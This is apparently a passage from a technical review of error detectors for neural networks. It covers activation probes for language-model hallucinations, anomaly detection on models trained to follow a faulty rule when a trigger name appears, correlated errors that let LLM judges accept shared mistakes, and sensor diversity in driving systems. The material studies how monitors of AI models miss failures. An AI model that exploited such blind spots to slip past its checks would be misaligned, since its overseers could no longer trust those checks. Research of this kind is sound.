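Tong, Bai and colleagues argue in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) that no single detector does best everywhere because different errors arise at different points in the process. In their first example, they ask a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart worked with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton did work with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Both men worked with Warner Bros. Records, and Tong and colleagues suggest that training had tied the label's name more strongly to Clapton.

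Their model of the choice, slightly simplified, is

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ [π(right) / π(wrong)] × [P(question | right) / P(question | wrong)]

where π is the overall strength of the association that leads to each answer, and the other ratio measures how well the question's wording fits the two associations. If the wrong association is four times as strong and the wording favours the right one by three to one, the odds are 3 to 4 and the model gives the wrong answer 57% of the time. (This treats the proportionality as an equality.)

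To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues gave three models extra training on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, repeating some facts more often than others. The more often a fact linked to one person appeared in training, the more the model favoured that person when the fact appeared in a question. Repetition alone can therefore shift an answer, which supports the explanation of the Chicago error.

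Their detector removes the phrase on which the answer depends most, then measures how the remaining phrases affect the model's choice. Without "Warner Bros. Records", those phrases can lead the model to choose Stewart. If the original answer was right, the removal usually leaves the model unsure instead of favouring the alternative. This tests something that a single set of activations may not reveal, but it requires many runs of the model and a competing answer.

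Tong and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Detectors expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model has not learned the fact | Disagreement between repeated answers, or activations |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Comparison with outside evidence |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but the wording triggers another association | Removing phrases |
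| Unstable inference | The answer changes from one run to the next | Disagreement between repeated answers, or activations |

The researchers estimated the mix of errors in several question datasets and compared detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K contains school math problems, and DROP contains questions about a given passage.

| Questions | Context distraction, share of errors | AUROC, removing phrases | AUROC, best probe on activations | AUROC, repeated answers |
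|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, known facts | 57% | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| GSM8K | 47% | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 |
| DROP | 57% | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 |

The results on questions about scientists fit the theory well, and the probe's score of 0.730 on them is not far from Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 on associated errors. The results elsewhere fit poorly. Removing phrases worked best on TriviaQA, where few errors came from distraction, and worst on GSM8K, where nearly half of them came from distraction. Almost half of the TriviaQA errors came from wrong knowledge. Outside evidence should be the best check for such errors, but a detector that compared answers with evidence reached only 0.823.

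Tong and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by noting that a mathematical error may be spread over many steps instead of depending on one phrase. They also caution that they assigned the labels by different rules for each collection. Different errors do seem to need different detectors, but these four categories do not yet reliably predict which detector will work.

### Warnings that don't predict the final answer

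Some activations contain information that a model's words do not. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly changed the result of an earlier step. For example, an earlier reply might state that three boxes of twelve pencils contain 37 pencils. A linear probe distinguished changed contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of mistake that were missing from its training data.

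The models' written output contained no such warning. The four standard models never hedged, and when the researchers asked for confidence scores, most were very low or very high. Answers with very low scores were wrong about as often as those with very high scores. Six measures based on the output probabilities were also far worse than the probe at detecting the changed step.

But the same probe could not predict which changed contexts would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the suspect step, the probe raised far fewer alarms, but the answers did not improve. The probe had detected a real property of the context, but that property evidently did not determine whether the final answer was right.

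A probe used as an alarm for changed contexts would also miss most ordinary errors. It should not fire on clean problems, but the standard models got 69% to 77% of those wrong. If the probe were the only detector, nearly all of these errors would be joint failures.

The near-chance result has two limits. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to recognize changed contexts and then reused it to predict failures, so a probe trained on failures might do better. The models also solved few problems even without the change, so there were few right answers that the change could have made wrong.

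*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a model's reliance on an irrelevant detail can be detected from its activations. One of the paper's physics problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas tested, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest area and the largest.

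They built 155 such groups of four prompts and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. A group counted as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the labelled groups were sensitive for Qwen and 23% were for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest drops came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 when the correct answer was 6.928.

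In one test on Qwen, reading the model's activations added little to what its output probabilities already revealed. Before the model had written anything, a probe on its eighteenth layer predicted which groups were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that read the model's written reasoning reached only 0.599. A simpler classifier, based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.727, and its difference from the probe could easily be due to chance. With false alarms at 10%, the probe missed 71% of sensitive groups and the simpler classifier missed 64%.

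The probe mostly detected types of problem that tend to cause trouble. It was poor at detecting whether a distracting number was close to the answer, the condition that produced the largest drops. Mishra and colleagues could not show that it works on an area of physics missing from its training data. A group can also be sensitive even if all four answers are correct, as in the floor-area problem, so sensitivity is not the same as error.

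### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" models

Unlike the probes above, mechanistic anomaly detection needs no labelled examples of the failure it is meant to detect. Like the image detectors that read features, it flags inputs whose activations differ from those recorded when the model's behaviour was trusted.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, judging sentiment and answering questions about city populations. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions, then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

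In an earlier version of these tasks, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every faulty one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts without "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. On Mistral, this made detection harder or no easier on every task except one. The earlier success had apparently come at least partly from recognizing a name rather than a faulty way of answering.

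No detector worked on every model and task. The best average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but only 0.791 for Llama. Both figures come from detectors that also had access to the unlabeled test questions; detectors with access only to trusted data did somewhat worse. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC was always below 0.8 and often close to chance.

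Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, and an alarm then correctly flags the mechanism but wrongly flags the answer. The relevant questions for joint failures are those on which Alice and Bob disagree, where the best detector's AUROC was 0.964 for Mistral and 0.766 for Llama.

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scoring rules, but tasks that were hard for one combination were usually hard for the others. The results of Mahalanobis distance and a method based on neighbouring activations had a correlation of 0.97. This gives little reason to expect one method to catch what the other misses, though it does not prove that they miss the same inputs.

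## Whether a model's own activations reveal more than another model's

A model's own activations may contain evidence of its failures that another model's activations lack, such as traces of an unsuccessful attempt to recall a fact. A second model's activations could then show that a question is hard, but not that the first model is about to get it wrong. Alternatively, most of what makes a question hard may be visible in the question itself, in which case an outside model would reveal nearly as much without inheriting the first model's mistakes. Language models are well suited to testing both views because researchers can train a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's errors.

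### Predicting errors from the question alone

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it began its answer. To predict whether a given model would answer correctly, they trained one linear probe on that model's own activations and separate probes on the other models' activations.

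On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not generally predict its errors better than another model's activations did. On factual questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage, of about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting other models' errors, so they probably just contain more information about questions in general. In mathematics, other models' activations worked as well as a model's own, or better.

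Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This agreement could make private evidence hard to detect. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, models A and B are both right on 5,000 and both wrong on 3,000, while only A is right on 1,000 and only B is right on the other 1,000. Suppose also that B's activations show only whether B will be right. A probe that uses them to predict A's success will be correct 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.79, even though it has no evidence specific to A. It will be wrong on all 2,000 questions where only one model is right.

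Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned simply to reverse the other model's result. On these questions, the model's own activations did better than the best outside source in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The model's own activations still had no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes did better on GSM1K.

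Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is a share of the remaining room for improvement:

gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

In a follow-up that included a larger model, Gemma's own activations raised the AUROC on disputed TriviaQA questions by 0.034 over the best outside source, closing 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside source and 0.53 for Gemma's own activations. The same calculation for the full test set gives 0.73 and 0.75. Across the three models and three factual datasets, probes on a model's own activations score between 0.50 and 0.57 on disputed questions. These scores are averages over layers, and choosing the best layer increases the advantage over outside sources to between 0.03 and 0.08. A model's own activations seem to contain some evidence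 that another model's lack, but this evidence is weak on disputed questions, where it would be most useful.

Testing only disputed questions also puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because any evidence about the other model's own success is misleading on all of them. Part of the gap may come from this disadvantage and not from extra information in the model's own activations. The disadvantage would still mean that the other model's activations contain evidence specific to that model, so it doesn't rule out private evidence, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

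The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. In mathematics, difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any model can process. Even on factual questions, much of the evidence was also available to other models. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. The probes were probably detecting familiar subjects, much like the "known" and "unknown" directions that Ferrando and colleagues found.

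### Judging an answer that is already written

A detector that runs after the model has answered can use the answer as well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which answers to a large set of exam questions were right. Each model judged its own answers and the other's, either with the answer shown or from the question alone:

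| AUROC | Llama judges, answer shown | Qwen judges, answer shown | Llama judges, answer hidden | Qwen judges, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answers | 0.788 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen's answers | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Llama's errors. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. A model that knows the right answer can recognize a wrong one. When the answers were hidden, Qwen's lead nearly disappeared.

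Averaging over both models cancels out Qwen's general advantage. With answers hidden, the average AUROC is about 0.755 when the models judge themselves and 0.743 when they judge each other. With answers shown, the averages are 0.813 and 0.830, respectively. On these figures, private evidence adds at most about 0.01 to AUROC, while replacing Llama with a better-informed judge of its answers adds 0.09.

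The pattern was similar without any training. Of five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. It scored 0.844 on Mistral-7B's answers, while Mistral-7B scored 0.633 on its own answers. But an outside judge that succeeds because it knows the answers will help less on questions it can't answer. Operators of the strongest available model may also have no better-informed judge to use.

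Xiao and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. This copy predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The first copy had about eight times as many examples, which may explain part of the gain, but the extra examples could help only if the models' errors had something in common.

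These judges gave their verdict as a probability of "yes", so a probe might still find more information in their activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes for invented names and facts typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower in AUROC on text from other models than on text from the model whose activations they read. Gupta and Buscaldi found in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) that a smaller outside model could match or beat Mistral-7B at locating the token where a hallucination begins. Their test set had only 57 such tokens, so the outside model's small lead is weak evidence that it was better, but the result does not suggest that Mistral's own activations had a large advantage.

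Evidence from models' written accounts of themselves is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave under pressure or when using tools, but a model's predictions matched its behaviour no better than other models' predictions about themselves did. Neither result shows what a probe could find in activations, which can contain information that never appears in the text.

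### What activations add to the visible text

A model that writes out its reasoning gives an outside reader more information. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether the model's activations provide information beyond that text. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a small "looped" model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Given a few facts and rules, the model had to determine whether a statement was true, false or undetermined. Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

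A probe on the activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. The probe might have done better because it detected hard questions, rather than because it used information available only in the activations. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, reached 0.681. The activations alone reached 0.683, and everything together reached 0.734, an increase that could be due to chance.

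Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. The last column below shows how often each detector rated the right answer higher. DeBERTa is a separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens.

| Detector reads | AUROC, first set of questions | Right answer rated higher, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 52% (with facts about the question) |
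| Word frequencies in the text | 0.641 | 75% |
| Text, using DeBERTa | 0.770 | 72% |
| The model's activations | 0.758 | 74% |

The probe detected something besides difficulty, but so did a simple word count. It was right in 76% of pairs where the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one, and in only 52% of the others. Kirin's results are consistent with a model rushing to a wrong conclusion, and the rush is visible in its wording.

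DeBERTa's result on the first set depends heavily on how the answers are graded. Some answers state more than one conclusion, and when Kirin graded them by the first conclusion instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. The comparison between answers to the same question used only 73 pairs. On school math problems and on another version of the model, the probe's results were indistinguishable from chance.

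### The same error in two places

Even if a model could recognize its own error, it might not correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two different places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong statement, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same statement appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

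blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models evidently had the information needed to correct many of these errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two models that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting the activations along this direction led the models to correct more errors in their own replies. The blind spot probably arises because ordinary training examples rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

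Giving the reply to a fresh copy of the same model as a user's text could therefore avoid the blind spot for errors like the ones Tsui planted. But when the models received mistakes they had really made and left uncorrected, also presented as a user's, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A copy might still flag some of the others, since a checker only has to raise an alarm. The result does suggest that presenting the text as someone else's does little about errors that come from missing or false knowledge, and that a different model has to check for those.

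### Errors that different models share

A different model is a better observer only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
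|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm when its answer differs from the model's. If the checker is also wrong on half of the model's errors, and picks the same wrong option as the model in 60% of those cases, it will miss 30% of the errors. If it picked among the wrong options at random, it would miss 17%.

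Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often in the Hugging Face collection, but only 2.2 points more often in Helm. Models with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often in the Hugging Face collection. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 5 points more often in the Hugging Face collection and 13.5 points more often in Helm. Choosing a checker from another company therefore removes only a small part of the agreement.

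Part of this agreement could come from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would not choose among them at random. Weak models may also prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, after accounting for overall skill, this preference produced the largest pattern in 24 models' right and wrong answers. Most of that pattern came from one very small model, so letter preference is unlikely to explain why accurate models agree.

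Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of the probabilities each model assigns to the options. It compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. With a and b as the average probabilities they give the right option, and m options per question, the expected agreement is

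ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

For two models with a = b = 0.8 and four options, the expected agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is about 0.31. A κ of zero would mean they agree no more often than independent models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks tested. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

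In the same study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, so a judge that shares another model's mistakes will tend to accept them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

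### Measurements on newer models

The strongest models of 2026 show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In a wider set of six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and much weaker open ones was only 0.07.

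The weaker models are not necessarily better checkers. The approximate rates below follow from these correlations if the model under guard is wrong 8% of the time, a leading checker also 8% and an open one 34%, and the checker raises an alarm whenever it prefers the other response:

| Checker | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, if independent | 8% | 8% |
| Leading model, correlation 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
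| Open model, correlation 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The open model would catch more errors, but it would also reject a third of the right answers.

The correlation of 0.56 may overstate how many mistakes the leading models share, because some of the reference answers may be wrong. If every judge is right where the reference is wrong, the comparison counts a shared error. If this happened in 4% of cases and made up half of each judge's apparent errors, the correlation would be about 0.48 even if all real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But they ran that test on the open models, which make far more errors of their own, so it is weak evidence about the leading ones. The earlier results of Goel, Strüber and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem, since even a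 fairly strong model got only about half of their questions right.

Models also shared errors in two other studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. An audit of that study's answer key suggested that wrong labels were not the main cause.

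*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A forecasting error is the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who give every event a 60% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 60% were the best possible forecast. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided that the human studies measured errors in the same way.

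One result seems to contradict the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions with a misleading detail. The weaker open models overlapped most in their failures, and Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model, overlapped least with the others. The study measured overlap as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number that at least one failed. A model with 10 failures can't score above 0.2 against one with 50, even if the other model failed the same 10 questions. Claude's low overlap may therefore reflect its accuracy as much as any difference in its mistakes.

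### Which dependence an outside model removes

A detector that reads a separately trained model doesn't depend on the training run that produced the guarded model's error. This removes the covariance between the detector's failures and the guarded model's failures at a fixed input. The covariance between difficulties remains, because the two models can still fail on the same questions.

The covariance at a fixed input can be negative, and removing it then makes the detector worse. The closest available measure of that loss comes from the factual questions on which Ashuach and colleagues' models disagreed, where it was a few hundredths of AUROC. There was no loss in mathematics. Both results come mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from probes that read only the question.

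An operator may also find it hard to tell whether two models are separate. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The remaining dependence will matter more for some types of error than for others. Another model trained on similar text may well have the same false associations, such as those behind Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations, and its activations would then look like successful recall too. But errors caused by harmless changes of wording overlapped little between models in Simhi and colleagues' tests. An outside model should therefore be more useful for detecting these errors than for detecting those caused by false associations common in the training text.

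## Making a detector fail on different inputs, and measuring whether it does

A developer who wants a detector to fail on different inputs from its network can change what the detector senses, how it learns or what it checks. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, call choices like these "diversity-seeking decisions". A project manager can make these decisions but can't directly control their effect. Developers can measure afterwards whether two parts fail on different inputs, but have little basis for predicting it. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that similarities can reappear inside parts that look different from the outside, and advise developers to look for them explicitly.

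| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Faults and blind spots of the network's sensor | Weather that affects both sensors, calibration, clocks |
| Encoder, trained separately | Features lost in the network's own training run | The image itself, gaps in shared training data |
| Training data | Gaps and misleading cues in the network's data | The image itself, cues common to both collections |
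| Training objective | Pressure to discard whatever does not separate the classes | The image itself, gaps in shared training data |
| Hand-written rule | Everything the network learned from examples | The sensor, wrong answers that obey the rule |

None of these changes makes a hard scene easy, so some inputs may defeat both parts in every case.

### A second sensor

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. Bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, and metal objects can mislead a radar but not a camera. If that is right, developers can test each sensor system separately and avoid more than a billion hours of driving with the complete system. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but according to the paper, the camera should miss real objects while the LiDAR should report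 objects that aren't there.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between different networks' errors on small classification tasks. The correlation was still about 0.60 when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights. To imitate different sensors, they gave each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the errors were still not independent. Special loss functions could reduce the average correlation to zero, but they made the individual networks less accurate.

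A correlation of 0.60 matters a great deal when errors are rare. If two networks are each wrong on a share p of inputs, and their errors have a correlation of φ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If two networks each have an error rate of p = 1% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on one input in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.6, both would be wrong on about 60 in 10,000.

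Two different sensors can also fail through something they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a calibration fault, which shifts one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a monitor may also share clocks and internal states with the system it checks.

A second sensor also helps only with some tasks. Ferreira and colleagues describe using LiDAR to check whether the shapes a network outlined match the measured distances, and a second camera to find objects the network missed in the first camera's image. Both checks depend on geometry. A simple sensor signal can't check a purely semantic task, such as telling a cat from a dog, because it contains no answer to compare with the network's.

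### A separately trained encoder

A detector can read the same camera image through an encoder of its own. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared such detectors with others that read the guarded network, which labels every pixel of a street scene. Some of the separate encoders had learned from ImageNet. Others were foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images. These are the shares of unfamiliar scenes that the detectors missed at 5% false alarms:

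| Detector reads | Real obstacles on the road | Inserted objects | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded network, energy | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Guarded network, nearest neighbours | 78% | 91% | 88% |
| Guarded network, gradients (GradNorm) | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 62% | 75% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, a foundation model | 36% | 66% | 47% |
| Swin-B trained on ImageNet | 44% | 53% | 35% |
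| Swin-B from Grounding DINO, a foundation model | 16% | 2% | 0% |

The best separate encoder beat every detector that read the guarded network, but separation explains only part of its lead. The two separate Swin-B encoders had the same architecture, yet one missed 44% of the real obstacles and the other missed 16%. Their training data and objectives differed, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Foundation models were not always better. CLIP's ResNet-50 missed more foggy scenes than its ImageNet counterpart, and far more than GradNorm.

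These are misses on unfamiliar scenes. Keser and colleagues also used their best detector to filter street scenes from India for a network trained on a European collection. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised the network's mean accuracy only from 62.8% to 65.2%. The detector was therefore weak at detecting this network's errors, even though it was excellent at detecting unfamiliar scenes.

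Changing both the training data and the objective may make errors even less correlated. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that models trained with different objectives on different large datasets can make uncorrelated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues' small classifiers probably differed less in data and objective, which may explain their correlation of 0.60. But language models from different companies share many errors, so separate origins alone don't guarantee that errors will be uncorrelated.

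*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, October 2026) compares two checks on a model's answers, a second call to the same model and a call to a different one. An alarm was raised when the second answer disagreed with the first. Of GPT-6.1's 23 misses, a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed four and a cheaper model exposed 14. But the cheaper model also raised more alarms. When both checks accepted the same number of answers, the cheaper model exposed nine misses and the second call exposed six.

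### Scoring what the encoder fails to explain

If detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, as Dietterich and Guyer proposed, they will miss an anomaly that has all the familiar features plus something new. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, add a second score for the new part:

A(x) = F(x) + w × G(x)

Here a higher score means a *less* familiar image. F(x) is the sum of the distances from the image's features to the two closest stored features of normal images, and w is a weight. For G(x), they use a B-cos network, whose entire computation for a given image reduces to one linear calculation. The weights of that calculation, θ(x), form a kind of picture of what the network responded to, and G measures how badly it matches the image:

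G(x) = 1 − cos(θ(x), x)

A scratch that the network ignores is in the image but not in θ(x), so it raises G.

Both scores use the same encoder, but G also uses the image. Two images with identical features can therefore get different values of G, which is impossible for a detector that reads only activations. This advantage applies only to defects visible in the pixels. To find new classes of object, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute G from the activations of an inner layer, so G cannot recover information the network lost before that layer.

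Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks. The average improvement over eight benchmarks is smaller, with AUROC rising from 93.9% for the best earlier method to 94.6%. (The paper prints 95.3%, but that is not the average of its eight results.) On photographs of industrial defects, the new method scored 89.3%, while PatchCore, a specialized method, scored 99.1%. They trained the encoder for anomaly detection itself, so their tests involve no separate classifier whose errors the detector could catch or miss.

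### Rules and parallel object detectors

A rule-based check needs no training, so it can't learn a misleading cue from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues mention one that flags an object if it keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames, and another that turns the highway code into logical conditions. But such a check misses any error that doesn't break its rule. The first would miss a truck that the network labels as an aeroplane in every frame. Checks built on knowledge of a particular application also seem to raise more false alarms. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, a simple braking rule with its own sensor missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best.

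Another approach is to run several complete object detectors in parallel and raise an alarm about any object on which they disagree. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for such systems:

Cov_OD = 1 − (average share of objects that every model gets wrong)

Cer_OD = 1 − (average share of objects that at least one model gets wrong)

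"Objects" here include false detections. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both models find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3.

With an alarm for disagreement, the joint failure rate is 1 − Cov_OD and the alarm rate is Cov_OD − Cer_OD. Nagao and Machida's results from a driving simulator then become:

| Models | All right, no alarm | Alarm | All wrong, no alarm |
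|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 76.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 70.2% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| FCOS and SSD | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |
| Five different models | 62.8% | 32.8% | 4.4% |
| YOLOv8n on five camera views | 68.7% | 21.6% | 9.7% |

The two measures also limit how often both models in a pair could be wrong if their failures were independent. The two error rates add up to (1 − Cov_OD) + (1 − Cer_OD), and their product is largest when they are equal. With independent failures, both YOLO models would therefore be wrong on at most 3.6% of objects, and both FCOS and SSD on at most 3.9%. The actual rate is at least 4.1 times the rate expected under independence for the YOLO pair, and at least 1.8 times for FCOS and SSD.

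Nagao and Machida conclude that different architectures cover more of each other's errors. This is true of the best pairs, but pairing SSD with any of the YOLO models did about as badly as pairing two YOLO models. Comparing architectures by name or diagram is evidently a poor substitute for measuring how much their errors overlap.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a better final answer either. With five cameras, at least one view was right for 90.3% of objects, compared with 80.6% for the central camera alone. But mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, fell from 0.522 to 0.387 even when the system kept every detection. The system could reach 90.3% only if it had a way to pick out the right view for each object.

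### Independent detectors know less about the network

A detector that reads only the input is independent of the network and easier to build and maintain, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate a network's failures without inspecting the network. Two networks can learn different features from the same data, so a separate encoder may flag images that the monitored network handles well and accept others that the network gets wrong. Ferreira and colleagues recommend input-only detectors when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliable within them. Otherwise they favour detectors tailored to the network, which are more likely to capture its actual weaknesses.

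In a compromise that roboticists call introspection, the detector reads the raw input with its own features but learns from a record of the guarded network's past failures. It can then learn, for example, that this network has trouble with wet roads at night, without depending on what the network's layers retain. But it learns only from failures that somebody noticed and recorded, and a retrained network may have different ones. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that access to the activations would improve such detectors, though it would also make them partly dependent on the network's layers again.

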